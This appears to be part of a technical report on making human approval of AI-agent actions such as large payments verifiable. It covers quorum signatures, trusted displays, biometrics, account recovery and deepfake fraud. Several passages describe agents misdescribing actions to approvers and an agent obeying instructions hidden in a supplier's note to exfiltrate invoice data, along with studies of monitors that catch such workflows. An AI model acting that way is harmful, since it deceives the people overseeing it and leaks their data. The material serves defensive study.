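Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft extends binding to a group. Each manager goes through the full signing process separately, and all of them sign the same action digest. If two signatures are required and only one manager signs, the action is not authorized. The draft does not allow a group signature or a shared signing session, so every manager can refuse independently.

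Each manager's signature also covers a digest of the approval policy. If the company changes its rule from two managers to three, signatures from before the change do not count under the new rule. The payment system must get the policy from a source it trusts, not from whoever delivers the signatures. Otherwise, someone could deliver one signature with a policy that requires only one. The payment system must also repeat all the checks, in case the system that collected the signatures skipped some.

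A company can accept signatures from any two of the four managers or require particular people to sign in order. The order of signatures is harder to prove than their number, because a timestamp shows only what time someone claimed. Earlier versions of the draft linked each approval to the previous approver's request, but someone could prepare all the requests in advance, so the links didn't prove who had signed first. In the September 2026 version, the treasurer signs a digest of the purchasing manager's completed approval, including the signature, so the manager must have signed first. This still doesn't prove what time either of them signed, or that the treasurer looked at the manager's decision.

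Even when two managers sign the same digest, they may not have seen the same description. A dishonest system could describe the payment as being for steel to one and for software to the other, and both signatures would be valid. Schrock recommends flagging any differences between what the approvers signed and, for high-value actions that must be approved in a set order, showing each approver the earlier decisions. A trusted display also helps, because it generates every manager's description from the same stored payment.

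Schrock distinguishes a quorum of people from a common technique in which a company splits a secret key into several shares and needs a minimum number of them to use it. Combining the shares proves only that someone had enough of them, so one person who had collected the minimum could act alone, and no record would show that anyone had reviewed the payment.

EP-QUORUM is still a draft, and the current version expires on 10 March 2027. Schrock has published checking programs in three programming languages, and they agree on a shared set of test cases. However, all three come from the same project, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would interpret the rules the same way. Schrock also says that no formal proof exists for the new way of linking signatures.

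### How much binding and a trusted display help

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU against attacks that alter what the approver sees, what the device signs or what the system runs afterwards. In scripted tests, four ways of changing or reusing an action after approval always worked when the approval was not tied to the action, and never worked against ASU.

The trusted display made the biggest difference when the agent misdescribed what it was doing. The researchers asked 15 language models from 9 companies to act as approvers for 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked similar. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% with the trusted display. Every model improved, with individual refusal rates rising from a range of 13% to 52% to a range of 90% to 100%.

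The improvement came from the information the models were shown, not from better judgment. In many of the tests, the agent's description left out the harmful part, so the models had nothing to catch. For example, one email was addressed to an extra recipient whom the user had not mentioned. All 15 models approved it from the agent's description and refused it when the display listed both recipients. The 98% is therefore good evidence for showing the real details, but it is not an estimate of how many harmful requests a model would catch in a real company, because the test requests were few and handmade, and the approver could usually spot the problem by comparing the display with the user's task.

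The display also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, up from none with the agent's description. For 88 of the 103 refusals, the models gave as their reason the placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Real messages contain oddities too, though, so a company that shows approvers more detail should expect more questions about harmless requests.

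Whether the display includes the agent's explanation may also matter. The explanation did not mislead the 15 models when they could see the real details. But when the researchers simulated an approver who always believes the agent, attacks succeeded 54% of the time even with the trusted display, the same rate as with a description written by the agent. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The researchers assumed the approver's trust rather than measuring it, but the result still gives companies a reason to be careful with agent-written justifications such as those Stripe allows.

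Using a second device added nothing measurable. A trusted confirmation on the same computer as the agent matched ASU's phone approval in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every comparison on a separate benchmark. The three differences came from an "allow similar" option that only the phone version offered. With a careless approver, that option raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because a single approval also covered later actions.

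The tests never gave the attacker control of the computer's display, which is when a separate phone should help most. Kodathala and colleagues still consider a phone worthwhile if the agent's computer might be compromised or if the company may later have to give an outsider proof of who approved the action. A company that trusts the computer's display and has a limited budget should probably improve the description before buying new devices.

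The approvers in these experiments were all language models or simulations with assumed error rates, so the results don't show how often finance managers would notice a wrong account number.

### When the exact action is still the wrong one

Binding guarantees that the payment sent is the one the managers approved, but it doesn't guarantee that they were right to approve it. If a forged email supplied the new account number, the trusted display will accurately show the fraudster's account, both signatures will be valid, and the gate will send the payment.

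A harmful result can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Following instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. The approver can see the problem only if they know where the file's contents came from.

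Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that shows both an action and its consequence. The user's original restriction appears at the top, word for word. The exact file and recipient appear below it, followed by a statement that the file was built from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The approver can open the log entries behind this statement. The information comes from a monitor that records which files the agent used to make each new one, so it doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The approver has to decide whether the action is a violation, because the screen doesn't label it as one.

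The researchers tested this screen against three others with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
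| Also the original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 39 out of 120 to 29 when the same facts were arranged around the consequence, but this difference may be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. There is somewhat stronger evidence that people decided faster with this arrangement than with the full log.

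Exact details helped these volunteers much less than the trusted display helped the language models. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because many of the unsafe requests given to the volunteers looked harmless even with every detail visible. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were unpaid and recruited through social media. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, and a finance manager who sees one bad payment in a thousand may be less alert than they were.

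The new screen did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on a connection across several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the new screen and 7 of 30 with the full log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a simple diagram might work better.

They also tested the monitor without human approvers. It detected 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. When the monitor could block actions itself, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks. These were small language models in scripted situations, but the results suggest that software can stop many such sequences before they reach a person.

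The monitor works well only if it has a complete record of what the agent does. When the researchers gave it incomplete records, the share of harmless tasks the agent finished fell to 76.7%, because the monitor blocked whatever it could not trace. An accounts-payable agent that passes invoice data through an unmonitored spreadsheet would create the same problem. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these uncertain cases to a person, with the missing evidence marked. This would keep some legitimate work from being blocked, but it would also add the hardest requests to the approvers' workload.

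## How a biometric check ties an approval to a person

The gate can use a valid signature on the $480,000 payment to identify the key that signed it, but not the person who used the key. Someone other than the finance manager who owns the key could have picked up the manager's phone and signed. Many devices therefore check a fingerprint or face before they sign.

### Templates, scores and thresholds

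A biometric check starts with enrolment. The manager presses a finger on the sensor a few times, and the phone turns the images into a template, a compact record of features such as the points where the skin's ridges end or split. At each approval the phone takes a new reading and scores how similar it is to the template. It accepts the finger if the score reaches a threshold.

Two readings of the same finger are never identical, because the skin may be damp or the finger may land at a different angle. Suppose the system scores each match from 0 to 100 and accepts scores of 70 or more. The manager usually scores about 90, but might score 65 with a cut on the finger and be rejected. A stranger usually scores about 20, but one in many thousands might score 72 and be accepted.

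The false match rate is how often the system accepts the wrong person in a comparison, and the false non-match rate is how often it rejects the right one. Raising the threshold to 80 would keep that rare stranger out but reject the manager more often. Lowering it to 60 would do the reverse. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), designers usually favour a low false match rate, because a person the system wrongly rejects can try again or use another method.

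Test reports often give a false accept rate and a false reject rate instead. In *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standards, applies these rates to a whole transaction rather than a single comparison. A transaction may include several attempts before the device decides. If the device allows more than one attempt, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per transaction is stricter than the same limit per comparison.

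### The odds for a random impostor

Suppose a stranger finds the manager's phone and tries their own finger on it. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, each attempt fails with probability 0.9999. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

1 − 0.9999⁵ ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

A stranger has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being accepted within five attempts. NIST allows five consecutive failures before the device must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 failures, the device must switch off the biometric check. By then the stranger's chance would have risen to about 1 in 200. Both limits double if the device can detect fakes well enough. These probabilities assume that attempts are independent, which is closer to the truth if the stranger tries a different finger each time, because a finger that scored 20 the first time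 will probably score about 20 again.

The risk also grows with the number of fingers the manager enrols, because a stranger can match any of them. For B fingers, each with a false accept rate of p, the FIDO Alliance calculates the combined rate as 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ, which is roughly B times p. It caps the combined rate at 1 in 10,000, so a manufacturer that wants to let people enrol four fingers must reduce the rate for each finger to about 1 in 40,000.

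False rejections also matter when two people must approve a payment. If the false non-match rate is 5%, both managers pass on the first attempt about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so at least one of them has to try again on roughly one payment in ten.

### Detecting fakes

All these odds assume that the impostor uses their own finger. Testers call this a zero-effort attempt, and the FIDO Alliance warns that the false accept rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. Faces and fingerprints are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on what they touch. A good copy of the manager's fingerprint may score about as well as the manager's finger, so a stricter threshold may not stop it.

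Liveness detection is meant to confirm that the sample comes from a living person at the sensor. A face system might measure depth to rule out a flat photograph. The technical name is presentation attack detection, and the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test it. The standard's main measure for a complete system is the share of fakes of a given kind that the system accepts as the enrolled person.

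The FIDO Alliance bases its own test on this standard. A laboratory enrols 15 people and fakes each person's finger or face using 14 different methods. Six of the methods are simple, such as printing a photograph, and take a layperson less than a day. The other eight take some skill and up to a week. The laboratory presents each of the 210 fakes ten times, which gives 150 trials per method and 2,100 in total.

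The device must pass separately for each kind of fake, so rejecting all the others does not make up for a weakness against one material. At the stricter certification levels, it may accept at most 7% of each kind, or 10 of the 150 trials. The looser levels allow 15%, or 22 trials. The laboratory does not test fakes that take experts more than a week to make. A thief might well do that much work to steal $480,000, so a certificate is weaker evidence for a large payment than for an ordinary login.

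If a device accepted a certain kind of fake 7% of the time, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of five independent attempts would succeed, compared with 0.05% for a stranger using their own finger. This is close to a worst case for a device at the stricter levels, because manufacturers usually aim well below the limit to be sure of passing, and a fake that fails once may keep failing. The attacker also needs the phone and a usable copy of the fingerprint. Still, the false match rate alone greatly understates the risk of a targeted attack.

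A second approver helps most against chance matches. A stranger with both managers' phones and five attempts on each would have a chance of about 0.05% × 0.05%, or 1 in 4 million, of getting past both checks. The advantage shrinks if one of the managers is the thief, since that manager can approve with their own finger and only has to get past the other manager's check. The company also can't multiply the odds this way for forged samples. If both managers use the same model of phone, a method that works on one will probably work on the other.

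### What NIST and FIDO require

NIST wrote its SP 800-63B-4 guidelines for US federal agencies. The FIDO programme certifies the biometric parts of phones and security keys at four levels.

| Standard | Wrong person accepted | Right person rejected | Fakes accepted, for each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO level 1 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| FIDO level 1+ | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| FIDO level 2 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
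| FIDO level 2+ | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| NIST | 0.01% | 5% (recommended) | 7% (recommended) |

The FIDO figures are per-transaction limits in laboratory tests, while NIST's first two limits apply to comparisons. The plus sign indicates a larger test. Levels 1 and 2 need only 25 test subjects, who form 300 pairs. If none of those pairs produces a false match, the laboratory can be 80% confident that the true rate is below about 0.5%, which is not enough to show a rate of 0.01%. The plus levels need 245 subjects, who form almost 30,000 pairs. At levels 1 and 2, the manufacturer must support a rate of 0.01% with its own data, which the laboratory then checks for consistency with its smaller test. One passage in FIDO Alliance's requirements assigns the 0.01% laboratory limit to levels 2 and 2+ instead, but a test with 25 people could not support it.

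Level 2+ is the one to look for in a device that approves large payments, because the tests at the other levels are less strict against either strangers or fakes.

NIST used to allow a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Systems must meet the current limit for every demographic group at one fixed threshold, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where those affect accuracy. FIDO has an optional test for differences by age, gender and skin tone, but it covers only false rejections, so passing it does not show that false matches are equally rare in every group.

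NIST requires liveness detection for faces, recommends it for fingerprints and irises, and bans voice comparison. FIDO still has a test procedure for voice, so a voice system could in principle earn a FIDO certificate and be unacceptable under NIST's rules. NIST also allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device, such as a phone or security key. It requires a non-biometric alternative for everyone, so a company that follows these guidelines can't insist that every manager approve by fingerprint.

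### Matching on a phone or on a server

With most passkeys, the phone stores the fingerprint template and does all the matching itself. A successful match unlocks the private key, which signs the payment request. The company receives the signature but never the fingerprint. The FIDO Alliance requires this arrangement for biometric components built into its certified devices. To impersonate four managers, an attacker has to obtain four devices.

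In a remote check, the manager's camera or microphone sends a face or voice recording to a server, which compares it with a stored sample. NIST prefers matching on the device because attacks on a central server can affect many people at once. If an organization matches centrally, NIST requires it to authenticate the sensor, or the device containing the sensor, before taking a sample, and to protect the connection to the server.

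An attacker can also send the remote server a recording that never passed through the camera. This is called an injection attack, and it is one way to deliver a deepfake. Tests that show fakes to the camera do not cover it. The FIDO Alliance's separate programme for remote face checks requires manufacturers to document their defences, but the laboratory only checks the documentation and does not attempt an attack. One possible defence is to shine colours on the person's face in a random order, which is hard to reproduce in a video made beforehand. NIST added injection attacks to its guidelines in the latest revision, and the certification body Kantara has since published matching criteria, as Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports.

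The advantage of remote matching for an approval gate is that the server can compare the manager's face with their passport photograph, which links the approval to a named person. A phone can establish only that the finger belongs to someone enrolled on it, so the company has to know from its own records who that was. For routine approvals, a company would probably do better to verify each manager's identity carefully once, when it registers their passkey, and leave later matching to the device.

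### What a passkey tells the gate

The technical standard for passkeys on the web is WebAuthn, and W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) is its current version, which the web's main standards body published in August. When a manager approves a payment, the device signs two pieces of data:

- The authenticator data contains a digest of the website's identifier, a counter and several yes-or-no flags.
- The client data, which the device signs in the form of a digest, contains the website's address and the challenge from the gate.

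A gate such as ASU puts the payment's digest into the challenge, so the device's signature covers the payment indirectly.

One WebAuthn flag shows that a user was present, which usually means only that someone touched the device, as anyone holding the key can. A second flag shows that the device verified the user with a PIN, a password or a biometric check. The difference is easy to miss when setting up a gate, because WebAuthn's default setting is "preferred", which means the device verifies the user only if it can. A gate for large payments should use "required" and refuse any signature without the second flag. NIST treats a login as single-factor if that flag shows that the person did not use a PIN or biometric.

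The second flag doesn't show whether the person used a fingerprint or a PIN. *Exploring Webauthn Use Cases* (2022) explains that the server receives only a true or false value. WebAuthn once had an optional extension for reporting the method, but no browser ever supported it. In a discussion among the standard's developers, Bradley (2024) doubted its usefulness for two reasons. Phones mostly rely on their own screen lock and may not be able to report which method the person used. A website could also reject people after a successful check and tell them to try again with a PIN. The developers removed the extension from the draft in June 2024 (Cappalli, 2024, *#2069 remove UVM extension*).

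A company can learn more about the device through attestation, a signed statement from the manufacturer that identifies the model. The company then knows which methods the device supports and can refuse devices without a fingerprint reader. But a device with a reader normally accepts a PIN as well, so the company still won't know which one the manager used. This flag is therefore not enough evidence to record "approved by fingerprint" in an audit log.

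The flag doesn't identify anyone either. W3C says that repeated use of a passkey with verification indicates the same user each time, but it counts people who share a device as one user. If two managers enrol their fingers on a shared tablet and use the same passkey, the gate counts them as one approver. A manager who registers two phones has two keys, which can be matched to one person only through the company's records. The gate therefore has to count registered people, whichever devices they use.

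Many passkeys sync between a person's phone, tablet and laptop through a cloud account, so the manager's key may exist on several devices. Another WebAuthn flag shows whether a key can be backed up this way. A company that wants each approval to come from one known device can refuse keys that can be backed up.

A phone's front camera can capture the manager's face while they are reading something else, so for face recognition NIST also requires an explicit step, such as pressing a button, to show that the person meant to respond. It generally requires the biometric check to be separate from unlocking the phone as well. Otherwise, unlocking the phone to read a message could satisfy the check for a payment the manager had not yet seen.

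### The IBM, Auth0 and Yubico scheme

Several companies now offer or are developing ways to tie an agent's action to a person. In the scheme from IBM, Auth0 and Yubico, a policy engine checks each action an IBM agent proposes. Routine actions go ahead. For a risky one, Auth0 uses the CIBA standard to send the details to a person's own device, and that person approves the action by tapping a YubiKey, a small hardware security key. Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting who co-wrote the announcement, gives the example of a request reading "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X."

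According to the announcement, the tap shows that the person is physically present and that the approval belongs to "a specific verified identity". But a tap alone shows only that somebody was holding the key. Yubico's *User Presence vs User Verification* makes the same distinction. A company that wants evidence of who approved the action has to require a PIN or a fingerprint too.

The scheme requires one approver. A company could extend it to two managers by sending each a separate CIBA request and counting the answers itself.

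### Signing individual actions with YubiKey 5.8

Version 5.8 of the software for Yubico's security keys, released on 21 July 2026, includes a preview of an extension that signs exactly the data it receives, without adding the website's details or WebAuthn's flags. Standard cryptographic tools can check these signatures, whereas ordinary passkey signatures need software built to check them, according to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*. Each signature takes one touch. The extension uses a separate key that cannot log anyone in, and Yubico has proposed the extension for the next version of WebAuthn, according to Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics*. The company warns developers not to use the preview in production yet.

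Yubico's *Code and connections* reports that developers at a programming event in August built prototypes that used the extension to bind a person's touch to the exact details of an agent's payment. ASU already does this with ordinary passkeys, so the extension's main benefit is a signature that more systems can check.

Data signed in the new format contains no flags, so the signature doesn't show whether the key verified its user. Developers set the verification policy when they create the key, according to Yubico's *Class PreviewSignExtension*, so an auditor needs a reliable record of how the company created each manager's key.

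A YubiKey has no screen, so the manager depends on a trusted display elsewhere to know what the touch will sign. An item on the FIDO Alliance's website therefore goes too far in describing the touch as proof "that a human consciously authorized that specific action".

Several managers could use these keys to sign the same payment, each with their own YubiKey, and the gate would count the signatures. But in Yubico's preview, a single YubiKey can have any number of public keys, which outsiders cannot link to one another, to protect privacy. Two signatures from one manager's YubiKey could therefore look like signatures from two managers. A rule that the keys must differ, such as the one in Schrock's draft, would not prevent this unless the company also recorded which person each public key belongs to.

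The same feature can weaken the link between a touch and an action. One prototype at the event, Sybil-Bounded Swarm, used a single touch to authorize a fleet of agents for a set period. That may suit low-risk work, but the person who touched the key has not approved any particular action the agents take.

### Consumer payments: Verifiable Intent and AP2

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent for people who let an agent shop for them. It combines the consumer's verified identity, the instructions they gave the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. According to the FIDO Alliance, the consumer must complete a biometric step before the agent can finish a purchase. The shop, the card issuer and anyone settling a dispute each see only the parts of the record they need.

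The record lets a bank compare what the consumer asked for with what the agent bought. If the consumer told the agent to buy running shoes for under $100 and it spent $300, the bank could see the mismatch. But if the consumer approves the instructions in advance, the agent may choose the exact shoes and the shop within those limits, whereas a finance manager who approves one supplier's account number leaves the agent no such choice.

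Verifiable Intent works with Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a wider framework for delegating payments to an agent and proving that the user authorized them. Both serve a consumer who delegates a purchase to an agent, and neither requires a second person to approve it. A business could require two people to approve a purchase before using either one, but the bank or shop would have to rely on the business to enforce that rule.

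Google and Mastercard have contributed the two designs to the FIDO Alliance, where a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using them to write specifications for payments by agents. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) set up another working group on how people authorize agents and how services can recognize an agent acting for a verified user. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired that group at its launch. The group's announced aims cover a user and that user's agent, and do not mention approval by several people. Companies that need a quorum to approve an action will probably have to keep adding that requirement themselves for some time, even if the new standards succeed.

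### Presence without judgment

If the equipment works and the company registered the right people, a successful check is good evidence that an enrolled person was at the device and responded to a request. Consent, as W3C defines it, also requires the user to read, understand and agree with what the prompt asks, and a touch or fingerprint is only a sign of that agreement.

A manager can pass the fingerprint check without giving real agreement. One might touch the sensor during a meeting to dismiss the notification, another might approve because a director is standing over them, and a third might believe the forged email. In each case the fingerprint would match, and the gate would receive the same signature and flags as it would from a manager who had phoned the supplier first.

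## How identity checks on approvers fail

A signature from a manager's passkey is only as trustworthy as the company's record of whose passkey it is. The company creates that record when it enrols the manager and changes it whenever the manager replaces a phone. An attacker may find it easier to get their own key listed under the manager's name than to copy the manager's fingerprint.

### Enrolling the right person

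Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, looks for ways to hijack accounts under NIST's rules. A service verifies a person and opens an account, then attaches one or more keys to it. If someone else steps in between, for example by opening the enrolment link in the manager's email, the verified name is attached to a stranger's key and every later signature will look valid. The simplest remedy is to do both steps in one sitting, with a colleague who checks the manager's passport and watches them register the key.

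Companies that enrol people remotely usually compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the parts of this process separately. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, most systems could match a selfie to a document, but the results for checking the documents themselves were "soberingly poor". If an impostor puts their own photograph on a forged passport, their selfie will match it. A company with only four finance managers to enrol can probably meet each of them in person.

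### Adding a device or replacing a lost one

Before adding a key, NIST requires the account owner to log in at the strongest level the account already supports or at the new key's level, whichever is lower. A manager who has only a password can therefore use it to add a first passkey, and so can anyone who has stolen the password. According to a headline on the FIDO Alliance's website, attackers are enrolling their own passkeys because they can't steal existing ones.

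When the new key is on a different phone, the manager links the two devices with a code. NIST requires the code to work only once, expire within ten minutes and never be sent by email, because an attacker could trick the manager into handing it over. The service must also notify the manager through a separate channel and explain how to report a change they didn't make. That notice may arrive after the new key starts working, so a payment gate should also block new keys from approving anything for a set period, perhaps a day.

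A manager who has lost every key needs account recovery. NIST recognizes four methods: a code the owner saved earlier, a code sent to a known address, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeated identity check. Services may add their own method, such as talking to a support agent, if they analyse and document the risk.

Help desks are a weak point because their staff have to help people who can't prove their identity in the usual way. An impostor who knows a manager's job title and holiday dates may sound just like the real manager calling about a lost phone. If the help desk resets the account, the impostor can register a new passkey with their own fingerprint.

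One remedy is to let the help desk suspend a key easily but not issue a new one. NIST similarly accepts a single factor, such as a password, for reporting a lost key, because leaving a stolen key active usually does more harm than disabling one by mistake. To restore access, the company can repeat the in-person check or have a second employee call the manager on a number already on file. For accounts with the highest levels of both identity proofing and login security, NIST requires a biometric comparison with a sample taken in person at enrolment.

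### PINs, shared phones and open sessions

Most phones accept a PIN when the fingerprint fails. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets a minimum of four characters, recommends six, and allows at most ten wrong entries in a row. Ten guesses have a 0.1% chance of finding a random four-digit PIN and a 0.001% chance of finding a random six-digit one. A stranger is less likely to guess a random six-digit PIN than to match a fingerprint by chance.

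The danger comes from people who know the manager, such as a colleague who has watched them type the PIN. That colleague needs only one attempt, and on many phones can also use the PIN to enrol another fingerprint. NIST allows the same PIN to unlock both the phone and the key. For large payments, a company could instead issue a hardware key with its own PIN, which the manager would type in public less often.

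If a manager's partner has enrolled a fingerprint on the manager's phone, the partner can sign as the manager, and the gate will receive an ordinary valid signature. NIST advises public services not to refuse shared devices, since families often have only one phone, but that reason doesn't apply to a payment gate. The company can issue phones for approvals, forbid managers from enrolling anyone else's fingerprints, and refuse to register one device for two approvers.

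A manager can also pass every check in the morning and then leave the approval page open. According to an article on the FIDO Alliance's website, an agent acting with the user's permissions can start hundreds of actions after login without further proof. An agent that controls the manager's browser could then approve its own request, as with Snowflake's web votes. The remedy is to require a new signature for each approval. NIST wants the phone or security key itself to establish that the person responded, so that malware on the computer can't respond on its own.

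### One person, two approvals

A gate that checks for two names and two keys can still accept two approvals from one person. The second account might be one the manager used as a contractor, or one that belonged to a former employee. If the manager has that account's key, both signatures on the $480,000 payment will be valid. The company can prevent this by linking each approver to one staff record and revoking employees' keys on their last day.

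An administrator who can reset accounts could reset two managers' logins, register their own key for each, and approve a payment twice. Raising the quorum from two to three would only require them to reset a third account. Snowflake requires approval to reset an approver's password, which prevents this attack if the administrator can't give that approval alone. A company can also tell the other approvers about every reset and block the reset account from voting for a day or two.

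Recovery settings can accidentally undo the separation between approvers. NIST lets people name trusted contacts to receive recovery codes. If two finance managers name each other, each can receive a code that helps unlock the other's account. An assistant who reads both managers' email might collect the codes for both accounts. A company auditing a gate should list everyone who can approve, reset or recover each account, and check whether any one person could produce two approvals.

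### The Arup video meeting

In January 2024 fraudsters took about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from the engineering firm Arup without breaking into any account. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office had received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. According to Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*, the message described a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and joined a video call.

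On the call, the employee saw what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* puts the number of staff at four to six, and says the finance chief mostly gave instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry. Every participant except the employee was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person.

According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, the fraudsters had prerecorded the meeting using public video and audio, so it involved no interaction with the employee. They ended it on a pretext and sent the rest of their orders by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, the South China Morning Post reports. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. By the time police received a report on 29 January, all the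 money had gone, HKFP (2024) reported.

Seeing several colleagues on the call probably reassured the employee, because faking a whole meeting used to require several accomplices. But the people who sent the invitation also supplied every face on the call. If they could fake one colleague, they could fake the others too, so the extra faces added no evidence that the meeting was real. Confirmation had to come through a channel the fraudsters didn't control, such as a call to the finance chief on the number in Arup's directory.

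More recent frauds have used the same idea with voices. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) describes US charges against three people over about $129 million taken from companies between 2024 and 2026. In the scheme it describes, a fake chief executive calls about a confidential deal, and then a fake lawyer calls with the bank details. None of the three has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one deny them. *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a similar fraud against the bank Fideuram, which sent $108 million and had yet to recover about €36 million.

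A gate that accepts only passkey signatures would not count a face on a video call as an approval. The Arup employee and a second manager would both have had to sign, so the fraudsters would have had to convince the manager too.

Relying on approvers to spot deepfakes is risky. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, and they were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos. People asked to look for fakes also have an advantage over an employee who thinks they are in an ordinary meeting.

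Training may help people somewhat to spot AI-generated faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, taught volunteers to look for flaws such as hair that merges with skin. The volunteers' accuracy improved on images from most of the five generators tested, and had not fallen significantly five months later. But the study used still pictures of faces, and did not test whether training helps people who are taking orders from someone who looks like their boss.

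### Fakes at the camera and fakes in the software

Attackers can try to fool a remote face check by holding a fake up to the camera or by injecting video, which bypasses the camera. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) explains that injection appeals to attackers because good liveness systems easily recognize a screen, whereas an injected video never appears on one and loses little or no quality. According to Biometric Update, DHS has warned that ordinary meeting software such as Teams, Zoom and Webex lets a user substitute a software camera without the other participants knowing.

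The DHS trial found large differences in how well products detected fakes shown to the camera. Only one of 12 passive systems, which analyse the picture without asking the user to do anything, met the security threshold. It accepted 1.7% of the fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of six active systems, which ask the user to perform an action, met the threshold. One of those three accepted no fakes but rejected slightly more genuine users than the limit allowed.

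Identity checks that work well in a laboratory may reject genuine approvers elsewhere, such as in a dim hotel room. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems with 634 genuine volunteers. In office light, seven systems kept wrongful rejections below 3% on all three phones tested. Four met that standard when volunteers took their own pictures through an automated app, and only one met it in low light, where the worst system rejected 66% of people on one phone. If a company responded by loosening the check for managers who travel, impostors would also find it easier to pass.

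How well systems detect injected video is harder to judge because the published tests are smaller or come from vendors. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested their system in 108 live sessions, 72 of which were attacks using real-time face-swapping programs. The system asked people to turn their heads, change expression or cover part of their face, in random order. It missed 2 of the attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions.

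The random actions seem to have made fakes easier to detect. A standard detector rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session about 88% of the time when the person held still, and 99% of the time when the person was moving. But covering part of the face made one program's fakes harder to detect, possibly because that program handles objects in front of the face well.

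Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head. This would have exposed the recording used against Arup, but a live face swap can follow the instruction, so somebody still has to notice flaws in the swap. The study also had only six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group, so its error rates may not hold for other people.

Another approach ignores the face and looks for signs that the camera is software. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) reports results based on about 32,800 browser sessions. The researchers work for a company that sells identity checks, but their results are unflattering. The last column below shows how often two managers would both get through if their rejections were independent.

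| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected | Both managers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 73% |
| 1% | 68.3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 0.7% |

Only the first setting is usable, and it must be combined with other checks, as Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend for the method. They also report that training on more data improved the results.

The European specification for injection tests does not cover fakes shown to the camera, according to SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), so a company that uses remote face checks should ask for test results on both kinds of attack. An international standard for injection attacks is due in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*.

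### Coercion

Someone who threatens a manager can get past a fingerprint check without faking anything, because the manager's own finger matches and liveness detection correctly detects a living person. A PIN is no better, since the attacker can force the manager to reveal it.

A second approver in another building helps, because the attacker then has to threaten or deceive two people. A delay before the money leaves also gives the manager time to raise the alarm once they are safe. Some companies may want a duress PIN, which appears to approve the payment but holds it and alerts security. It works only if the manager remembers it under pressure and the attacker can't tell it from a real approval. None of these measures deals well with a director who pressures both managers, so approvers also need a private way to report pressure to someone outside the director's control.

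### Uneven errors, exclusion and leaks

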